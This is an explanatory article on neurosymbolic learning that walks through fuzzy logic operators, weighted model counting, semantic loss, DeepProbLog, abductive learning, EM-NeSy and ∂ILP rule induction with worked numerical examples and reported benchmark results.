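# Neurosymbolic learning with rules given, rules learned, and rules given in part

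## Logical rules, neural networks and how they are joined

Neurosymbolic learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules or programs. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are tuned during training until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks are good at classifying images and sound, but they need a lot of data, and it is hard to put an expert's knowledge into one or to get a readable explanation out. Logical systems have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An expert can add a rule in one line and a colleague can read it, but these systems handle noisy input and large problems poorly. Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures*, give this contrast as the main reason for combining the two, and concede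 that few machine learning practitioners had done so.

### Propositions, clauses and predicates

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "it is raining". Propositional logic builds formulas from propositions using AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). "If A then B" can be written as ¬A ∨ B, because it is false only when A is true and B is false. A literal is a proposition or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by OR. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, while one in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs of literals.

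Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a small CNF formula that is handy for nearly everything in this area:

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot b \lor c)$$

Let *a* stand for "it is raining", *b* for "the sprinkler is on" and *c* for "the pump is running". The first clause requires that it is raining or the sprinkler is on, and the second requires that the pump is running whenever the sprinkler is on. The same condition in DNF is (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ c), which means that either it is raining and the sprinkler is off, or the sprinkler and the pump are both on. Both versions are true in the same four of the eight possible situations, so they are interchangeable in ordinary logic, but the choice between them sometimes matters in neurosymbolic learning.

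Propositions get clumsy when there are many objects. First-order logic uses predicates, which are properties or relations with slots for objects, such as human(X) or partOf(Y, X), and allows rules with variables in those slots. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "mortal(X) if human(X)", a single rule that covers Socrates, Aristotle and everyone else. Grounding a rule means replacing its variables with actual objects in every possible way, so grounding this one with only Socrates and Aristotle gives two ground rules.

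The numbers grow with the variables. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, imagine an image with two objects in it and a rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest:

$$\text{chair}(x) \land \text{partOf}(y,x) \rightarrow \text{cushion}(y) \lor \text{armRest}(y)$$

A rule with two variables yields four ground rules when there are two objects and a hundred when there are ten. After grounding, "object 1 is a chair" is a proposition, and any technique for propositional logic applies. Grounding requires a finite set of objects. If the language has functions that build new objects out of old ones, grounding may never end.

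### A concept extractor and an inference layer

The standard teaching example is adding two handwritten digits. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) paired images from MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each pair only with the sum of its digits. For example, an image of a 3 paired with an image of a 5 was labelled 8, with no labels for the individual digits.

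Their model has two parts, and so do most of the models that matter here. The concept extractor is a neural network that maps raw input to concepts, which are symbols such as "digit 3" standing between the image and the rules. The inference layer derives the label from the concepts. For this task it holds one rule: if the first image shows *m* and the second shows *n*, the sum is *m* + *n*. The extractor does not commit to a single digit. It spreads probability over all ten, and the inference layer combines the possibilities:

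$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *c* runs over every combination of concepts, and *y* is the label. Suppose the extractor gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 9, and gives the second 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 0. The pairs that add up to 9 are 4 and 5, with probability 0.56, and 9 and 0, with probability 0.06, so the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to the sum 9. If 9 is the correct label, training raises that probability, mostly by making the extractor more confident that the first image is a 4 and the second is a 5, because that pair already accounts for most of it. Over many pairs, the extractor can learn to classify digits without any labelled digits. However, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the model can also get correct sums from wrong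 digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary image network that took both images at once and picked one of the 19 possible sums. In the extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the model with the rule learned faster and ended up more accurate. They attribute this to the ordinary network having to learn what to do with 100 pairs of digits, while the extractor only has to tell ten digits apart. The rule also works on longer numbers with no further training.

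Concepts can also be things other than digits. Marconato and colleagues use a driving task in which the concepts are "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian", and the label is whether the car may proceed. The rule is that the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the probabilities are 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, treated as independent, the probability of having to stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

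### Truth values between 0 and 1

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved a little, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This fails with hard truth values because a small change to a weight almost always leaves a true-or-false output unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for improvement.

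One remedy is fuzzy logic, whose truth values are numbers from 0 to 1. A network's output can then serve directly as the truth value of "object 1 is a chair", and the connectives become arithmetic operations. The three common choices of operations all define NOT *x* as 1 − *x* and agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1, but they can give different results for values in between. The last two columns of the table apply them to the sprinkler formula with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.25.

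| Fuzzy logic | x AND y | x OR y | (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) | (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.509 | 0.464 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under Łukasiewicz logic, the first clause of the CNF version, *a* ∨ *b*, is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In the second clause, NOT *b* is 0.9, and adding 0.25 takes the sum above 1, so the clause is capped at 1. The AND of the two clauses is 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 0.6. The DNF version, which is equivalent in ordinary logic, comes out at 0.4. Product logic also gives the two versions different values, but the difference is smaller. Gödel logic gives 0.5 for both. It also has an advantage when learned values have to be rounded to hard ones, which *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) exploits.

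The choice of logic matters even more for the slopes, because they determine what the network learns. In the chair example of van Krieken and colleagues, the network processes an unlabelled image. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to object 1 being a chair and 0.95 to object 2 being part of it, but only 0.5 to object 2 being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest. A person who knew the rule would probably suggest raising "cushion". The ground rule, written as a clause, has four literals, and its truth value under product logic is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.62. Its slope is 0.77 for "cushion" and 0.43 for "armrest", so training raises both, "cushion" faster. Training also lowers the confidence that object 1 is a chair, with a slope of −0.43, because the rule is satisfied if object 1 is not a chair. Gödel logic takes the maximum of the four literals, so training changes only "cushion".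 Łukasiewicz logic adds the literals, so all four get a slope of the same size.

Each of the three logics gives weak or no gradients for some inputs. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes where this happens for AND. In product logic, inputs near zero shrink the gradients of the others towards zero. In Gödel logic, only the smallest input gets a gradient. Łukasiewicz AND over *n* inputs is flat at zero unless they sum to more than *n* − 1, so three inputs of 0.6 give no gradient. Van Krieken and colleagues tested a large collection of such operators and found that many, including some of the best known, were highly unsuitable for learning, and that the combinations that worked best no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic.

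A deeper problem is that a fuzzy formula can be fully true without determining which of its variables are true. For example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) requires that exactly one of *a* and *b* holds. If both are 0.5, each clause equals 1 under Łukasiewicz logic, and so does the whole formula. Training would stop there, with the network still assigning 0.5 to both.

### The probability of a formula

The alternative is to keep every proposition strictly true or false and put the uncertainty into probabilities. The probability of a formula is then the total probability of all the truth assignments that satisfy it. Logicians call a satisfying assignment a model of the formula, so the total goes by the name of weighted model count:

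$$\text{WMC}(\varphi; w) = \sum_{I \,\models\, \varphi} \; \prod_{l \in I} w(l)$$

Each *I* is an assignment that satisfies the formula φ, and *w(l)* is the probability of a literal *l* in it. Maene and colleagues work this out for the sprinkler formula, with the same numbers as before, now read as independent probabilities:

| Rain (a) | Sprinkler (b) | Pump (c) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
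| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The sum is 0.475. Product logic gave 0.509 for the same formula because it treated the two clauses as independent, although both contain *b*. The weighted model count is the same however the formula is written, and it has usable slopes. The slope for *b* is the probability of the formula when *b* is true minus its probability when *b* is false. When the sprinkler is on, the formula depends only on the pump and has probability 0.25. When it is off, the formula depends only on the rain and has probability 0.5. The slope is therefore −0.25, so training to satisfy the formula would lower the probability that the sprinkler is on.

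The digit-addition sum has the same form, with combinations of digits in place of truth assignments. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) proposes this form as the general pattern of the field. In this pattern, a logical part determines which combinations count, a belief part weights them, and inference aggregates the product of the two.

Exact weighted model counting can require too much computation because each new proposition doubles the number of truth assignments. Three propositions have eight assignments, and thirty have about a billion. Adding two four-digit numbers from images involves eight digits, which have 100 million possible readings. Exact weighted model counting is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions, and Maene and colleagues point out that even an approximation with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. Sampling assignments at random works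 poorly early in training, when the network's predictions are still uninformed and a random draw hardly ever satisfies the formula. On four-digit addition, they found that sampled slopes became reliable only after about 700 training steps.

None of this proves that counting must take exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that an algorithm from OpenAI counts the solutions of CNF formulas with clauses of bounded length in less than exponential time. The algorithm will not help train networks, however. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

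In practice, rewriting the formula can remove the need for a table of assignments. In the DNF version, (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ c), the two halves can never be true together, and the literals within each half involve different propositions. OR can therefore become addition and AND multiplication: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. Knowledge compilation, which DeepProbLog relies on, finds such a form automatically, once, before training starts. Marra and colleagues warn that the compiled formula can be exponentially large, whereas the time needed to evaluate a fuzzy formula grows only in proportion to its length. Compilation therefore preserves the meaning of the rules, which fuzzy logic alters, but the calculation may not finish.

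### Who supplies the rules?

In the digit task, Manhaeve and colleagues wrote the addition rule themselves, so only the extractor had to be learned. The inference layer of the two-part model can be learned too, and *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn both parts. The learner's problem is then much bigger, because a rule for two digits assigns one of 19 sums to each of 100 pairs, which gives 19^100 possible rules instead of one. But hand-written rules can be bad, and Marra and colleagues note that a model built on low-quality clauses will be low-quality too, however well it learns the rest. The first thing to ask about any neurosymbolic method is therefore where the rules in its inference layer come from. Bizzaro and Daniele divide the whole field this way, into methods that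 inject hand-written rules into a neural model and methods that induce rules from data.

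## Rules written in full by people

Knowledge injection means building rules written by people into the training or the structure of a neural model. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) classified 117 injection methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*. They see the benefit as letting designers control a network with knowledge that a person can read. The rules can add a penalty during training, compute the answer from the network's outputs, or produce labels for the network to learn from.

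### Rules as a penalty

Gradient descent lowers a number called the loss, which normally measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. A developer can inject a rule by adding a second term that is large when the predictions break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed this one:

$$L^{s}(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\, x \models X_i} p_i \prod_{i:\, x \models \lnot X_i} (1 - p_i)$$

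Here α is a propositional rule, *pᵢ* is the probability the network assigns to the proposition *Xᵢ*, and *x* runs over the truth assignments that satisfy the rule. The sum is the rule's weighted model count, so semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds.

Take the rule that a picture shows exactly one of three animals, and a network that outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, treated as independent probabilities. Three assignments satisfy the rule:

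| Only true proposition | Probability |
|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| dog | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| horse | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |

The probabilities that only "cat", only "dog" or only "horse" is true add up to 0.582, and the loss is −ln 0.582, or 0.54. Outputs of one third each would give a loss of 0.81, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.04. The slope of the sum is 0.46 for cat, −0.39 for dog and −0.38 for horse, so a training step raises the output for cat and lowers the other two. This step needs no label, so the method is useful when most of the data are unlabelled. But the rule doesn't specify which animal is correct, so if the picture shows a dog, the same step makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on how good the underlying network already is.

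Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms and proved that, up to a constant factor, no other function satisfies them all. They also tried two fuzzy versions of the exactly-one rule in its place, but the network could learn nothing from either, because the first had a truth value of 1 whatever the network predicted and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1.

Semantic loss handles only propositional rules, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, went back to fuzzy logic and wrote their penalties in first-order logic. A neural network typically supplies the truth values of each predicate. One of their examples is the rule that friends of smokers normally smoke:

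$$\forall x, y:\; \text{smokes}(x) \land \text{friend}(x,y) \rightarrow \text{smokes}(y)$$

The model first scores the rule for each pair of people, computing "if A then B" as 1 − *a* + *ab*. Suppose "Ann smokes and Bob is her friend" has a truth value of 0.9 and "Bob smokes" has 0.2. The rule then scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28 for this pair. To get a value for "all pairs", the model combines the scores *a₁* to *aₙ* as follows:

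$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^k\right)^{1/k}$$

If one pair scores 0.28 and two others score 0.9 and 0.8, an exponent of *k* = 1 gives the plain average, 0.66. With *k* = 2 the result is 0.56, and as *k* grows it approaches the lowest score, 0.28. A developer who expects exceptions can therefore choose a small exponent. The model then combines the values of all its formulas into one value, and the loss is 1 minus that value. Labels are also written as formulas, such as "image 1 is a nine", and an annotator who could not decide can write "image 1 is an eight or a nine".

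The wording of a rule matters more here than in ordinary logic. In another of their examples, a condition holds for two objects out of three, and the conclusion has truth values of 0.7 and 0.8 for those two. Written as "for all objects, if the condition holds, so does the conclusion", the rule averages 0.83, because the third object counts as a full success. Restricted to the two relevant objects, it averages 0.75. If the condition held for only one object in a hundred, the first version would score close to 1 whatever the network predicted. The framework is still in use. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies it to business processes such as loan applications and adds a step that prunes rules.

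### Rules as the layer that computes the answer

A penalty applies only during training, so the trained network can still break the rule. DeepProbLog avoids this by making the rule its inference layer. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the program for digit addition has two lines. One declares a neural predicate, digit(X, Y), which takes its probabilities from the digit network, and the other is the addition rule.

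Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, and the training label is 3. The system grounds the program for the query "these images add up to 3", dropping every digit above 3 because none of them can contribute. Then it runs the network on both images and inserts the outputs as probabilities. Four pairs of digits remain:

| First image | Second image | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0100 |
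| 1 | 2 | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.4200 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |

The probability *P* of the sum 3 is 0.4525, and the loss is −ln *P*, or 0.79. To find out how a weight θ in the digit network should change, the system applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}\sum_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta}$$

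The first factor is −1/*P*, or −2.21. The second comes from the rule. If the first image is a 1, the sum is 3 only when the second is a 2, so the slope of *P* with respect to the probability that the first image is a 1 is 0.70. Likewise, the slope is 0.10 for a 0 or a 2, 0.05 for a 3, and zero for every higher digit. Multiplied by −2.21, these slopes become −1.55, −0.22 and −0.11, so raising the probability of a 1 lowers the loss seven times as fast as raising that of a 0 or a 2. The last factor is computed as in ordinary training of an image classifier. The same network also classifies the second image, and the system adds the contributions from both.

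Grounding and compiling took about 0.01 seconds for an example of this kind, and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game, the largest program in the paper. These steps don't have to be repeated for every example. Pairs of images with the same sum use the same circuit with different probabilities in it, so 19 circuits are enough for the whole addition dataset.

### Rules as a source of labels

Abductive learning, unlike DeepProbLog and the penalty methods, does not need gradients through the logic. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to a possible explanation. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) used abduction with a trial-and-error search to correct a network's interpretation of its input, and demonstrated the method on labelled equations.

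*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Suppose two images carry the label 8 and the network reads them as 3 and 6. A logic program checks this reading against the addition rule. Since 3 and 6 do not add up to 8, the program lists every pair that does, such as 0 and 8 or 1 and 7. The method then selects the pair closest to the network's prediction. If the network gave the first image 0.9 for a 3 and 0.05 for a 2, and the second 0.5 for a 6 and 0.4 for a 5, then "3 and 5" scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and "2 and 6" scores only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The network trains on 3 and 5 as if a person had supplied those labels. If the images show 2 and 6, both labels are wrong, and later rounds of training can reinforce the error.

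A label provides weaker supervision when more combinations of digits fit it. If two images of digits are labelled only with their sum, for example, a sum of 8 leaves nine candidate pairs. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) shortens such lists by comparing images across examples. If an image from a pair that sums to 8 looks nearly the same as one from a pair that sums to 2, it must be a 0, 1 or 2, which cuts the nine candidates to three. But if it also resembles an image from a pair that sums to 16, where only 7, 8 and 9 are possible, applying both comparisons would remove every candidate. The paper's method, CLIPPER, therefore solves an optimisation problem that discards as many candidates as possible while leaving each example at least one. Over 16 benchmarks, it improved accuracy by up to 48% for Scallop, a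 relative of DeepProbLog, and by up to 53% for another system, Dolphin.

Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, keep all the candidates and weight them. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for learning with hidden variables. The expectation step computes how probable each reading *z* is, given both the image *x* and the label *y*:

$$p(z \mid y, x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

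For the pair of images that sums to 3, the reading "1 and 2" gets a probability of 0.42 / 0.4525, or 0.93. The maximisation step trains the digit network towards these corrected probabilities and treats them as fixed, so no gradient passes through the rules. The network had given the first image a 0.60 probability of being a 1, and its target is now 0.93. The gradient of the new loss with respect to that output is −0.93 / 0.60 = −1.55, the same as in DeepProbLog. Seibt and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the network identical gradients when the expectation step is exact. The practical advantage is that the expectation step can use any inference program, including one that is not differentiable.

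The test task was adding numbers of up to 100 digits, which have too many possible readings to list. Each column of an addition affects the next only through the carry, so the belief propagation algorithm can compute exact probabilities without listing them all. The comparison model used the same algorithm and sent gradients back through it.

| Digits per number | Accuracy, gradients through the rules | Accuracy, EM-NeSy | Training time, gradients through the rules | Training time, EM-NeSy |
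|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 2.2 min | 1.3 min |
| 15 | 72.8% | 74.9% | 7.9 min | 2.0 min |
| 100 | 11.6% | 9.2% | 36.3 min | 8.5 min |

At 100 digits, peak memory fell from 90.6 to 35.5 gigabytes. Accuracy was low at that length, but even a classifier that read 99% of digits correctly would get all 200 right only about 13% of the time.

Approximate inference gave much less consistent results. When Seibt and colleagues kept only the most probable reading, as abductive learning does, accuracy on four-digit numbers dropped from 92.5% to 33.4% and varied widely between runs. They also drew random readings and weighted each by the share of constraints it satisfied. For finding the shortest path on a 12 × 12 map, this method reached 98.8% after 7 minutes of training, while A-NeSI, which replaces the inference with a neural network, reached 99.0% after more than 7 hours. On a 30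 × 30 map it averaged 69.6%, while an older method, I-MLE, reached 93.4% with far more training time. On 9 × 9 Sudoku grids, where the task is to tell valid grids from invalid ones, it scored 53.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the test grids were valid.

### What given rules buy

The original papers on semantic loss and DeepProbLog contain the clearest measurements of how a network performs with and without its rules. Both papers are several years old and used small networks. FASHION is a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

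| Task | Training data | Network alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, semantic loss | 100 labels | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| | 1,000 labels | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| | all labels | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| FASHION, semantic loss | 100 labels | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| | all labels | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| One-digit addition, DeepProbLog | 300 pairs | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| | 3,000 pairs | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| | 30,000 pairs | 93.5% | 97.2% |
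| Two-digit addition, DeepProbLog | 150 examples | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| | 1,500 examples | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| | 15,000 examples | 60.9% | 95.2% |

The rules helped most where labels were scarce. With all labels available, the exactly-one rule added nothing, because a network that fits its training labels already satisfies it. Most of the 20-point gain on MNIST can be achieved without a logical rule. With 100 labels, Xu and colleagues reached 96.3% using only a standard penalty on indecisive predictions, about two points below the result with the rule.

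Semantic loss made more difference with rules that are hard to learn from examples. In one experiment, the network had to output the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, and the rule required the output to be a connected path between the right endpoints. All training examples had labels. Adding semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. About 30% of outputs still broke the rule, because a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

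The addition figures also need some caution. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. In the two-digit task, the ordinary network could hardly have done well with 150 examples, because there were 199 possible sums to learn. The comparison at 15,000 examples is fairer. There the ordinary network reached 60.9%, and the rule raised accuracy by 34 points.

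More recent comparisons, such as those by Seibt and colleagues and by Naik and colleagues, tend to give every system the rules and vary how it computes with them. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, timed three systems on four tasks. DeepProbLog and Scallop took about the same time to train on digit addition, 5.8 and 6.5 milliseconds per example. On simple questions about images, such as whether a red shape is above a blue circle, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13. These timings help in choosing a system, but they don't measure whether the rules were worth writing.

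### Wrong, incomplete and unavailable rules

All of these methods assume that the rules are correct. Naik and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring that the true labels of every training example be among the candidates that the rules allow. Suppose someone listed the pairs that sum to 8 and forgot the pair 3 and 5. Abductive learning could never propose that pair, and EM-NeSy's expectation step would give it a probability of zero, however sure the network was. In DeepProbLog, it would add nothing to the probability of the sum 8. A penalty is less strict, since the labels can outweigh it, but it would still push the network away from correct answers.

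In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve and colleagues come close to testing a wrong rule. They replaced some of the sums in the training data with random numbers, which makes the addition rule false for most of those examples. With 60% of the labels replaced, the model with the rule still reached 92.9% accuracy, against 52.7% for the ordinary network. With 80% replaced, the two reached 46.4% and 8.8%. Adding a rule that a label may be random, with a probability that the model learns, raised the 46.4% to 73.2%. This is a mild test, though, because random errors partly cancel out, while a wrong rule would mislead the network in the same way on every example it applied to. Magnini (2026), in *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, also tests robustness by dropping data, adding noise and flipping labels, but leaves the rules intact.

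Correct rules can also be too weak. In another DeepProbLog experiment, each example had three images, and the only supervision was that the third digit is the sum of the first two. The network soon read every image as a 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a loss term that rewards varied predictions, and it worked reliably only at the highest of the three strengths they tried. In a further task, two networks had to read two coins from images labelled "same" or "different". Only 11 of 100 runs ended with the intended reading of heads and tails, and 33 ended with a different reading that fitted the labels equally well, a problem now known as a reasoning shortcut. Adding ten examples that also gave the side of one coin raised the number of runs with the intended reading from 11 to 92.

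Sinha and colleagues observe that most neurosymbolic systems need explicit, hand-crafted knowledge, such as rules, and that producing it for every new task is laborious. Large language models can now draft rules from a description of the task, but the drafts sometimes contain made-up content, so Sinha and colleagues recommend checking them before a system relies on them.

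## Rules learned from data

Rule induction means learning rules from data. The learner searches a hypothesis space, the set of formulas or programs it may choose from, for rules that explain the examples. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a long-established branch of this work, starts from background facts, positive examples that must follow from the facts and the learned rules, and negative examples that must not. Classical ILP systems enforce these conditions strictly, so a single mislabelled example can exclude the intended solution. They also need clean symbols as input. Most neurosymbolic methods replace the strict search with gradient descent, which tolerates some errors but requires a way to include a rule partially in the program during training.

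### ∂ILP: a weight for every possible rule

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, introduced ∂ILP, short for differentiable ILP. One of their small problems can be pictured as a road map. One-way roads lead from town *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c* and from *c* to *d*. The learner has to define reach(X, Y), meaning that a driver can get from X to Y. The six pairs of towns for which this is true are the positive examples, and the other ten are the negative examples.

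∂ILP generates its clauses, here if-then rules, from rule templates. A rule template is a fixed syntactic form that every learned rule must have. In ∂ILP it sets how many extra variables the conditions may contain and whether they may use learned predicates or only given ones. Every learned predicate has two clauses, each with its own template, and every clause has exactly two conditions, which may be the same condition repeated. In this problem, the first template allows no extra variables and no learned predicates, and 8 clauses fit it. The second allows one extra variable and requires a learned predicate, and 58 clauses fit. There are therefore 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions of "reach", including this correct one:

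$$\text{reach}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{road}(X,Y)$$
$$\text{reach}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{road}(X,Z),\ \text{reach}(Z,Y)$$

Each pair of clauses *j* and *k* has a weight *W*, and the softmax function turns the 464 weights into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_{jk} = \frac{e^{W_{jk}}}{\sum_{j',k'} e^{W_{j'k'}}}$$

The model then deduces facts with all 464 definitions at once. Every possible fact has a value between 0 and 1. The three road facts start at 1 and all others at 0. In each step, the model applies every pair of clauses to the current values, multiplying the values of each clause's two conditions. If a fact can be derived in several ways, the model keeps the highest value. It then averages the results over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities, and combines the average *y* with the fact's old value *x* as *x* + *y* − *xy*.

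Suppose the correct pair has reached a probability of 0.8 and the remaining pairs derive nothing useful. Three steps then give these values:

| Fact | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach(a, b) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| reach(a, c) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| reach(a, d) | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The loss compares these values with the labels. For a positive example, it is the negative logarithm of the value. The value of reach(a, d) is 0.8 cubed, because its derivation uses the learned definition three times, so its loss is 0.67. The loss on reach(a, b) is 0.01. A small increase in the probability of the correct pair therefore lowers the loss on reach(a, d) about thirty times as fast as the loss on reach(a, b). After training, the system keeps every clause with a probability above 0.1 and prints the result as an ordinary logic program.

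Evans and Grefenstette ran ∂ILP 200 times on each of 20 small tasks, with different random starting weights. On 11 tasks, every run found rules that also worked on new data. On harder tasks, most runs got stuck. For example, only 10% learned which numbers are divisible by three, a task that requires two invented helper predicates. A user can work around this by running the system many times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. This is less risky than with an ordinary network, which might have memorised the examples, because ∂ILP's rules contain only variables and cannot refer to individual objects.

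The choice of fuzzy logic had a large effect. When Łukasiewicz AND replaced multiplication, every run failed on five of the 20 tasks. One of these was determining whether a point in a graph lies on a cycle, which every run had solved with multiplication. The researchers attribute these failures to the flat region of the Łukasiewicz operator. They also tested the effect of errors in the data by swapping some positive and negative examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, the test error stayed at zero on four of six tasks and was small on the other two.

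The main limitation is memory. ∂ILP stores values for all possible facts under every pair of clauses, so the number of stored values is roughly

$$n\,(2T + 3|C|)\sum_{p}\, m_{p,1}\, m_{p,2} \qquad \text{with } n = |P|\,|C|^2 + 1$$

where |*C*| is the number of objects, |*P*| the number of predicates, *T* the number of deduction steps, and *m* the number of clauses generated from each template of a learned predicate *p*. The road map with four towns needs about 276,000 numbers. With 100 towns it would need 2.8 billion, or about 11 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. For this reason ∂ILP allows predicates with at most two slots, and the researchers did not try the larger standard ILP datasets. They had started with a smaller model that weighted clauses one at a time instead of in pairs, but it could not escape bad solutions on the harder tasks.

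A person also has to supply the templates, the given predicates and the number of helper predicates. To learn the even numbers, for example, ∂ILP received the predicates "zero" and "successor", room for one helper predicate, and three templates. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge the worry that such choices build in the answer. They point out that Metagol, a symbolic ILP system, needs more specific templates, which fix the exact position of each variable. They also tried searching through templates automatically, but this took a huge amount of computation. ∂ILP accepts only facts as background knowledge, so an expert who knows a useful rule has to supply the facts that follow from it. The researchers did this when they reused rules from one task in another.

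### Soft AND and OR neurons

A different approach builds the logic into the network, so that no one has to list the clauses in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, use neurons that compute a soft AND or a soft OR of their inputs *h*, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on each input:

$$\text{AND}(h, w) = \prod_j \bigl(1 - w_j(1 - h_j)\bigr) \qquad \text{OR}(h, w) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - w_j h_j)$$

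A weight of 0 removes an input from the operation, and a weight of 1 includes it fully. Suppose an AND neuron receives two true inputs, "it is raining" and "the sprinkler is off", each with a weight of 1, and one false input, "the pump is running". If the pump input also has a weight of 1, the output is 0. If its weight is 0, its factor in the product is 1, and so is the output. A weight of 0.4 gives an output of 0.6. Gradient descent can therefore remove a condition from a rule gradually.

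Wang and colleagues call the full network a multilayer logical perceptron. It alternates layers of AND and OR neurons, and one AND layer followed by one OR layer can represent a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Once every weight is 0 or 1, the network is a set of rules, and they call this discrete version a Concept Rule Set.

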